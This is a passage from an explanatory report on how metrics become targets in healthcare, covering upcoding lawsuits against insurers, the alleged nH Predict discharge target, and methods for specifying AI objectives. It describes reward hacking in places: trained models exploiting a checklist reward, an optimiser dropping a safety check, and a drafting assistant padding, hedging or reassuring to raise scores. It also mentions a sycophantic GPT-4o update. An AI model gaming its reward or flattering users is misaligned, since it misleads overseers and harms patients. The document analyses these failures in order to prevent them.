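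Neither settlement documents an injury to a patient. The government's cases concern payments, and a doctor might never act on an added code. But if an AI developer trained a model to suggest diagnoses using records that a company had searched only for codes to add, the training data would label the unsupported codes as correct, and the model would learn to suggest more of them.

### Nurses' forms in Massachusetts

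Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare on 29 May 2026 over a plan for people aged 65 and over in MassHealth, the state's Medicaid programme. The claims in the Attorney General's Office's complaint, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company*, are still allegations. The complaint cites internal messages, training materials and sworn testimony, so it shows in unusual detail how a target can reach the people who fill in a form.

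For members living at home, MassHealth pays the plan according to three levels of severity. In eastern Massachusetts in 2025, it paid about $1,306 a month for a member at level 1, $1,831 at level 2 and $4,265 at level 3. Level 2 requires a mental health or substance use diagnosis. Members qualify for level 3 if they need skilled care, such as nursing, every day, or if they need it at least three times a week and have difficulty with two everyday activities, such as bathing. A nurse employed by the plan visits the member and completes a long form. State software then applies fixed rules to the entries and assigns the level, usually without anyone at MassHealth reading the form.

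One question covers how much care the member received in the past seven days. The company's guidance on visiting nurses for level 3 members was allegedly "always 7 days/7 hours". The Attorney General's Office checked 88,696 level 3 assessments made between 2014 and 2024, and 99.3% listed nursing on all seven days. For 89.5% of those, the office found no claim for any nursing visit in the week before the assessment.

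If the claims data are complete, this is strong evidence that most of those entries were false. It is weaker evidence that the members did not need nursing, because people can need care and not get it. The complaint concludes that they did not need it, and calculates that UnitedHealthcare received at least $1.4 billion for members who did not qualify for level 3, compared with about $235 million if the state had paid for them at level 1. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's announcement, *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (2026), gives a far lower estimate of the overall loss, at least $100 million. In Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Sues UnitedHealthcare Alleging Medicaid Fraud*, UnitedHealthcare calls the complaint "meritless" and says the Attorney General is wrong to claim that these seniors should not be getting support.

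A second metric allegedly pushed nurses the same way. When the company assigned work, it counted one level 3 member as two level 2 members. Several nurses told investigators that they recorded extra diagnoses so that managers would not give them more patients, although the weighting itself seems sensible because sicker people need more attention. A higher level would bring the company more money and give an overworked nurse more time, so neither had much reason to correct a level that was too high.

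A separate team of nurses was supposed to check the forms. In April 2019 the company estimated that each checker could do five or six accurate reviews a day, and it had a backlog of more than 1,100 forms. That August, managers allegedly told the team to submit backlogged forms unchecked and assigned each checker 17 other forms a day. In 2021 they told checkers to stop comparing diagnoses with medical records, an instruction that one checker wrote "makes my eye twitch". From June 2022, forms from about half the nurses allegedly went to the state without review.

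MassHealth's own audits are the nearest thing to an official finding. In 2018 the agency examined 30 members' records and concluded that 16 of the level 3 assessments lacked support in the members' care plans. The sample is small and MassHealth was the payer, but the audit took place years before the lawsuit.

The complaint also contains some evidence of harm to patients. A former case manager said that the company told her to report seven days of nursing but to offer many patients only two, even if they needed more. Managers wanted to reduce the cost of support services, and in 2019 the plan introduced a stricter assessment for them. Members' appeals against cuts then rose considerably. The state later examined 60 members who had moved from level 3 to level 1. In 25 cases, years of assessments had shown no apparent change before the member's health suddenly "improved" on paper. A false severity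 level could bring in extra payments for years, and a member could then lose services when it was corrected. The complaint does not establish how many people became sicker as a result.

None of this required a learned model. The state's software followed its rules, and nurses knew which entries would bring "auto approval" of a level. Because processing was automatic, a single entry was worth thousands of dollars a month, and the company allegedly removed the people who might have questioned it.

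### How nH Predict's forecast may have become a target

The case most directly about AI concerns the opposite incentive, to provide less care. Many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation, and their insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to forecast how long these stays will last. Former patients and the heirs of others sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements.

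The alleged target was for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by STAT, which reported that internal documents show managers setting this goal.

In an invented example, Ellen and Fay are both forecast to stay in hospital for 16 days. Ellen would be ready to go home after 12 days and Fay after 20. The forecast is right on average and wrong by four days for each woman, which is reasonable for planning beds. To meet the one per cent goal, staff would have to discharge both women within four hours of the forecast, so Ellen would stay four days too long and Fay would leave four days too early. The forecast's measured error would drop to almost zero without any improvement in the model, and both women would be worse off.

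The insurer would also have more reason to enforce the goal for Fay than for Ellen, because a shorter stay costs it less. If developers later retrained the model on these stays, it would predict that patients like Fay need 16 days. Even the original forecast may reflect past limits on care, as the length-of-stay records did for the man on the fourth floor.

How harmful the alleged goal was depends partly on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average across a coordinator's patients. A coordinator judged on her average could let Fay stay 20 days if Ellen left after 12. But she would still have trouble meeting the goal if her patients were sicker overall than the model predicted.

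In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that the forecasting tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if this is true, the goal could still have affected patients. A doctor might sign every refusal but mainly see cases that coordinators raised because a stay was running past the forecast. Records of how managers judged and paid the coordinators would help show whether this happened.

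In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to give the plaintiffs documents on the forecasting tool's development goals and expected benefits, and on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. She also ordered the company to produce projected savings on post-acute care, and the performance evaluations and pay of staff who recommend such care, going back to November 2017. She excluded the tool's data, rules and source code. The case may therefore reveal a good deal about how UnitedHealth used the forecast but much less about how the model produced it.

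The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but the increase could also reflect other changes in how the company reviewed claims, and it does not show which denials were wrong. The judge was ruling on which documents were relevant and did not decide whether the company had broken its contracts.

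The case has moved slowly. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported that the company had obtained an extension to 29 April 2026 to produce the documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against claims for overpaid premiums, according to the plaintiffs' filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). By then, no court had decided whether the alleged target existed or had cut anyone's care short.

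### Which disputes reach the authorities

All these cases are American, partly because American law rewards people for reporting false bills to the government. The two former Kaiser employees whose lawsuits led to the settlement will share $95 million, and the former Aetna auditor will receive about $2 million. Someone who reports that a hospital chose an AI scribe for the minutes it saved, and that clinicians then missed errors in its notes, gets no comparable reward unless the errors also lead to false claims. Court records therefore contain far more about money than about overconfident answers or anxious portal users.

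These records also leave out organisations that set similar targets and avoided trouble, or that noticed a bad target and dropped it. In the five cases, managers set, or are accused of setting, metrics that conflict with accurate records or good care, but the cases cannot show how often this happens.

Future cases may be harder to detect. Former employees brought the Kaiser and Aetna lawsuits, and a nurse prompted the Massachusetts investigation by contacting the Attorney General's Office. These people could object because they had seen the practices themselves. If a developer put the same target into a model's reward, far fewer people would receive an instruction they could recognise as wrong and report.

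## Methods for specifying objectives and the tests of them

A written specification states what a system is for, what it may not do and what would count as failure. Clinicians, patients and auditors can read it and object to it before anyone trains or buys the system. A developer or hospital can write one in seven steps, from naming the goal to agreeing when to withdraw the system. The evidence covers individual steps rather than the whole procedure, and it is much better for some steps than for others.

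### Name the goal and who decides it

A developer may measure the time saved on messages when the goal is for patients to get a correct answer before their problem gets worse. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, asks developers to record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that the metrics in an impact assessment also need justification. Early tests of facial recognition did not compare accuracy across skin tones, so it took several years for people to notice that it was far less accurate for darker skin.

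The case for a one-page specification rests on past failures. The makers of the care-management score said it found people with complex health needs, but they trained it to predict cost. A specification would have put the stated goal and the training target side by side. Writing them down may not be enough, since Kernahan and colleagues found developers who knew that their label did not fit the goal and carried on, so someone who does not depend on the project needs the power to refuse approval.

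### List how the metric could rise while the goal falls

For each metric, the team writes down the easiest ways to raise it. In the 2000s, England set its hospitals a target for waiting times in emergency departments. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how some hospitals responded by cancelling planned operations to free staff for the emergency department, making patients wait in queues of ambulances, and putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. A few emergency nurses could probably have predicted most of these responses with little effort.

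There is good evidence that such gaming happens, but little evidence that listing the ways to game a measure in advance prevents it. *Building less-flawed metrics* also warns that the qualities people want in a metric, such as low cost, fairness and resistance to corruption, often conflict, and that metrics cannot solve every problem. If there are many easy ways to game a measure and nobody can think of a better one, the hospital can still collect it but should not reward anyone for it.

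### Test the metric on deliberately bad outputs

The team then takes good outputs, damages them in known ways and checks that the score falls. This step has the best experimental support. In the checklist experiments, running such a test before training exposed a weakness that the trained models then appeared to exploit. The models were small, but the test takes little enough effort to run on any reward.

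The answer key needs testing as well. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the first release of MedCalc-Bench, in which a language model reads a patient's case and calculates one of 55 medical scores. Older language models had helped produce its reference answers. An automated audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as clinically suspect. The team also recalculated the answers with newer software, and physicians worked out 50 cases themselves. The physicians' answers matched the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. These 50 were among the most disputed cases, so they do not show how often the whole benchmark is wrong.

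Wrong reference answers do more damage when developers also use them as a reward, because training then rewards the model for copying the mistakes. A model that Ye and colleagues trained on the recalculated answers scored 71.4% on their test, compared with 62.6% for one trained on the original answers.

### Change the weights and see whether the treatment changes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) gives sepsis treatment as an example of what reinforcement learning can aim to optimise. The model chooses the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

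Survival is the obvious reward, but Zhao points out that deaths are a sparse training signal. The model makes many decisions during a hospital stay but receives feedback on survival only at the end. Developers therefore add measures that give more frequent or varied feedback, but these have their own faults. Rewarding shorter stays, for example, can favour sending patients home too early, and a stay is also short when the patient dies on the second day.

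In an invented example, a developer scores each treatment policy as

reward = 100 × (share of patients who survive) − w × (average days in hospital),

where w is a weight the developer picks. Policy A gives vasopressors early, and 82% of patients survive with an average stay of nine days. Policy B relies on fluids for longer, and 80% survive with an average stay of seven days.

| Weight w | Reward for A | Reward for B | Policy chosen |
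|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73.9 | 73.7 | A |
| 1.1 | 72.1 | 72.3 | B |

Moving the weight from 0.9 to 1.1 changes every patient's treatment and results in two more deaths per hundred patients. At a weight of 1, the formula treats one life as worth 100 days in hospital beds. Hospital records cannot show whether that is the right exchange, because it is a value judgement, which the developer made here by choosing the weight. Zhao writes that if small changes to the reward produce very different policies, the study has found a specification problem rather than a best policy.

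A change of policy does not always matter. If policies A and B had the same survival rate and their average hospital stays differed by an hour, either would do. The team therefore has to compare patients' outcomes under each policy, as well as check whether the choice changes. Where people disagree about the trade-off, Zhao recommends reporting the outcomes separately. Clinicians and patients would then see that A saves two more lives per hundred patients but keeps each patient in hospital two days longer on average, and most would find it easy to choose.

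A well-chosen reward cannot fix misleading records. Doctors treat the sickest patients differently, for reasons that the records only partly capture, so a model may attribute deaths to a drug when the illness caused them. Zhao's paper is a single-author narrative review. Its advice on rewards is well reasoned, but it includes no new experiments to test that advice.

### Make unacceptable outcomes constraints

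Suppose a tool that drafts messages earns one point for each minute it saves and loses 1,000 points for each unsafe reply. Dropping a safety check saves a minute on each of 10,000 messages and lets through five more unsafe replies. The tool gains 10,000 points and loses 5,000, so optimisation removes the check. A penalty of 3,000 points per unsafe reply would keep the check, but would not prevent a shortcut that saved two minutes per message and let through the same number of unsafe replies. This is why Zhao argues that developers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards.

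A constraint rules out an action, however highly the objective would score it. Constraints work best on actions that the software controls. A hospital can stop an assistant from sending messages on its own, but no rule can guarantee that it never misses a heart attack. Some technical methods called constraints limit only the average amount of harm, so rare but severe harms can still occur. For these, Zhao suggests that developers may need to block particular actions and give clinicians authority over the system. Grouping checklist criteria, as ProRubric does, is a weaker protection because an answer that fails loses only some of its points.

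Constraints can also make a tool useless. An assistant that may never mention a drug will write safe replies, but it cannot help people who ask about their medication. The argument for constraints is mainly arithmetic and does not establish how many a system needs.

### Keep some measures out of training and check each group

Developers cannot detect that a system is gaming a measure by looking only at the measure it was trained to raise. The checklist experiments exposed the damage only because researchers had kept the shared physician criteria out of training. The audit of the care-management score likewise depended on a measure other than cost. The evidence for testing on a held-out measure is strong. However, the measure can become less reliable if developers test 50 versions and keep whichever does best on it, because they are then optimising for it too.

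The hospital should then break the results down by group, with enough patients in each group to detect differences. Suppose reviewers check 200 replies to Spanish-speaking patients and find no serious errors. The true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 1,000, which would be a serious disparity if the rate for everyone else were one per 1,000. Zhao argues more generally that a noisy finding of equality is not evidence of equal effects. Unequal treatment can also worsen over time when a system gives a group less help, records less benefit and then gives even less help based on that record.

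### Agree when to withdraw the system

The hospital should set this condition before launch, before anyone has announced the product's success. Zhao recommends that a substantial change in patients, staffing or results trigger a review, a return to the earlier system or a new trial. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows the risk of waiting, since the company withdrew it only after the public had used it.

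Withdrawing an AI tool can itself cause harm. LSE describes a multicentre study in which endoscopists who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became measurably worse at diagnosis without it. A hospital that switched off such a tool might therefore leave patients worse off than before it was introduced. To guard against this, the hospital needs to keep staff in practice and measure how well they perform unaided while the tool is still in use. Withdrawal is the step with the least direct evidence, because a few reversals do not show which trigger for withdrawal would have worked best.

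### A simulation of audits and bonuses

Preventing one kind of gaming may lead people to try another. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital. An administrator sets rules on incentives, bonuses and audits. Simulated staff respond by changing how they code patients, whom they accept, whom they delay, how much effort they make and who gets scarce resources. Their choices depend on profit, patients' health, bonuses and fatigue.

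As the researchers made audits more likely, staff inflated fewer codes but showed a stronger preference for simple patients over complex ones. Preventing staff from inflating codes more than doubled this selection. The audits had made false codes less profitable without making complex patients more profitable, so staff turned to the next easiest way to protect their income. An insurer that measured only coding accuracy would have judged the audits a success and missed the increase in patient selection.

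The hospital also paid bonuses based on a score that combined patients' health, waiting times, refusals and costs, but these backfired. Under a balanced mix of profit and quality incentives, the correlation between this score and patients' true health was −0.447 with no bonus money and −0.839 with the largest bonus fund. Treating a complex patient could improve health but still lower the score because of the cost of treatment.

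Wang and colleagues then had a language model search for better hospital rules. When the objective was profit alone, the search increased upcoding. With a mixed objective and penalties for unsafe results, it found rules that eliminated upcoding, halved refusals and kept about 75% of the funds that a profit-seeking hospital earned. This result is weaker than it appears, because one of the rule sets the researchers supplied as a starting point already produced no upcoding and nearly the same funds. The search could also change how the simulated coders weighed their options, which a real administrator cannot do, and it gave them a huge penalty for departing from the true code.

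A simulation can help a hospital decide where to look by showing that a harmful shift follows from a few plausible assumptions, but it cannot show how many real patients a hospital would turn away. Medi-Sim reproduced the direction of nine known findings about hospitals but was not fitted to any real hospital's data. An insurer that increases its audits could check for the predicted shift by counting the complex patients its hospitals refuse or delay before and after the change.

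### Several metrics, outside audits and the people affected

Thomas and Uminsky's 2020 paper recommends using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people, including those the system will affect most. The 2022 journal version, *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI*, also recommends audits by outsiders. The English waiting-time target shows why a second source helps. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed by researchers said they had been seen in that time.

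The claim that several metrics are harder to game than one has weaker support. Thomas and Uminsky take it from a business article, which gives the example of a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. They give no figures on whether gaming fell. A four-part score did badly in Medi-Sim, but that result counts more against combining measures into one score than against using several. Thomas and Uminsky themselves advise against combining them.

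Separate measures can fail together if they come from the same source. An AI scribe that pads its notes could raise coding completeness, a reader's rating of thoroughness and the billed level of the visit at once. Two measures from different sources, such as the electronic record and a phone call to the patient, may therefore protect patients better than four from the record alone.

Using several metrics can also blur responsibility, because every department can point to one that improved. A hospital can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which measure takes priority when they conflict, and by putting one person in charge. *Agentic Loafing* cautions that a named person may lack the authority, resources or real oversight to do the job. A hospital can test for this by checking whether that person can switch the system off without approval from the department that benefits from it.

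Outside audits have similar limits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) recommends independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of key findings, and direct involvement of the people most at risk. But auditors use metrics too, and *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* notes that this raises the problem of Goodhart's law again. A vendor that knows which cases an auditor will use can prepare for them. Auditors can make this harder by writing new cases each time.

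### A worked specification for portal replies

An invented group of clinics receives 10,000 portal messages a month and wants an assistant to draft the replies.

The goal is for each patient to get a correct reply they can act on, soon enough to prevent harm. A panel of patients, nurses, doctors and a pharmacist sets this goal. The patients include people who rarely use the portal and people who speak little English. The billing department may comment but has no vote. The medical director is responsible for the assistant and can switch it off.

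The panel lists the tricks it fears. The assistant could save time by leaving out questions, please patients by reassuring them, look careful by hedging every sentence, or raise revenue by mentioning old diagnoses. The panel then sets four constraints, which the software enforces:

- The assistant cannot send a message. A clinician has to open both the patient's message and the draft first.
- Messages that mention chest pain, heavy bleeding, suicidal thoughts or other listed warning signs go straight to a nurse, without a draft.
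- A draft cannot start a drug or change a dose unless a clinician has already signed the order.
- The assistant cannot add diagnoses or see what any code pays.

The developers reward drafts that clinicians judge correct and complete. A complete draft includes any question the patient needs to answer. The developers also use the squared-error rule described earlier to reward accurate confidence in factual statements. If the assistant is less than 95% sure of a statement about a patient's medicines, it must leave the statement out and tell the clinician why. This threshold suits a panel that considers the harm of a wrong statement to be 19 times the benefit of a right one.

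Before training, the team takes 100 good replies and makes five damaged versions of each. In separate versions, it deletes a necessary question, adds three paragraphs of general advice, multiplies a dose by ten, turns a justified doubt into a certainty, and inserts a false diagnosis. The reward must rank the original above all five damaged versions in at least 95 of the 100 cases. The nauseous woman whose physician asked about pregnancy would be a good test case, because the reply would still be polite and accurate without that question.

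The panel keeps these measures out of training:

| Concern | Measure | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | How often statements marked at least 90% certain are right, judged by clinicians who cannot see the marks | Confident errors |
| Uncertainty | Share of drafts that carry a warning to the clinician | Warnings so common that staff ignore them |
| Time | Clinicians' minutes per problem, including evenings and further messages within a week | Fast replies that only lead to another message |
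| Checking | Share of planted errors that clinicians correct | Clinicians sending drafts they have not read |
| Worry | Patients' worry before the reply and two days after it | Replies that alarm people needlessly |
| False comfort | Emergency visits in the week after a reassuring reply | Patients who feel calmer and should not |
| Coding | Unsupported and missing diagnoses in a random sample of charts | Records that message exchanges have inflated or left incomplete |

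Worry has to be measured together with emergency visits, because a chatbot could lower worry by telling everyone they are fine. The assistant must save at least 45 seconds per message, and the vendor earns nothing extra for saving more. The software stops any reply that still contains a planted error from reaching the patient. The panel checks all the results by language, age, race and disability, and phones some patients who never opened their reply.

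To check the withdrawal condition, reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen replies a month. Before the assistant arrived, about one reply in 1,000 contained a serious error, so they expect to find about two. The medical director switches the assistant off if they find six or more. If the error rate has not changed, this would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate tripled, the rule would have about a 55% chance of catching it in the first month and about an 80% chance within two months. Lowering the threshold to five would catch more real failures but cause about three times as many false alarms.

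At two minutes a reply, this checking takes the reviewers about 67 hours a month. If the assistant saves a minute on each of the 10,000 messages, it saves about 167 hours, so the review uses up 40% of the time saved. The clinics might review fewer replies after a good first year. A clinic that can't spare the time for review from the start should ask whether to use the assistant at all.

### Mending the metric or changing the payment

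Some critics, as summarised by LSE, argue that patients and frontline staff should first define the outcomes that matter, and that health systems should then enforce them through purchasing and accountability. The standard of evidence should also fit the setting. Where the alternative to an AI tool is no care at all, as for many people with mental illness in parts of Indonesia, demanding perfect evidence could also do harm.

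In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) argue that American hospitals' technology budgets are too small to cover what AI costs to build and sell. Some vendors therefore take a share of the extra revenue their coding software brings in. If a vendor gets 20% of that revenue, a visit billed $50 higher earns it $10 whether or not the code is right. The vendor would still profit from errors that raise the bill, however carefully the hospital specified accuracy. Jain and colleagues also note that US regulators at the time assessed whether a tool worked but not whether it was worth its cost, and that hospitals could buy billing software without regulatory approval.

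The two camps overlap, since Jain and colleagues also want hospitals to verify a tool's benefits before and after they adopt it. Their paper does not call for different owners, and one of its two lead authors worked for a venture capital firm. A more radical argument concerns who controls the system. Thomas and Uminsky cite the writer Slee, who holds that companies have an incentive to set rules for their algorithms that suit themselves. But changing the owner may achieve little if the payment stays the same. McLeod Health is a nonprofit, but it tracked coding and revenue when it tested its scribe.

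Whether to change the metric or the payment first depends on who gains from the error. The maker of the care-management score could correct most of its measured bias by changing the label, without any change to how insurers pay. A hospital that earns more from every added diagnosis has much less reason to find the false ones, so it will probably not use a better metric until the payment changes. Hospitals can start before Medicare does by paying vendors a fixed fee instead of a share of revenue, and by no longer rewarding their own managers for the severity of coded diagnoses.
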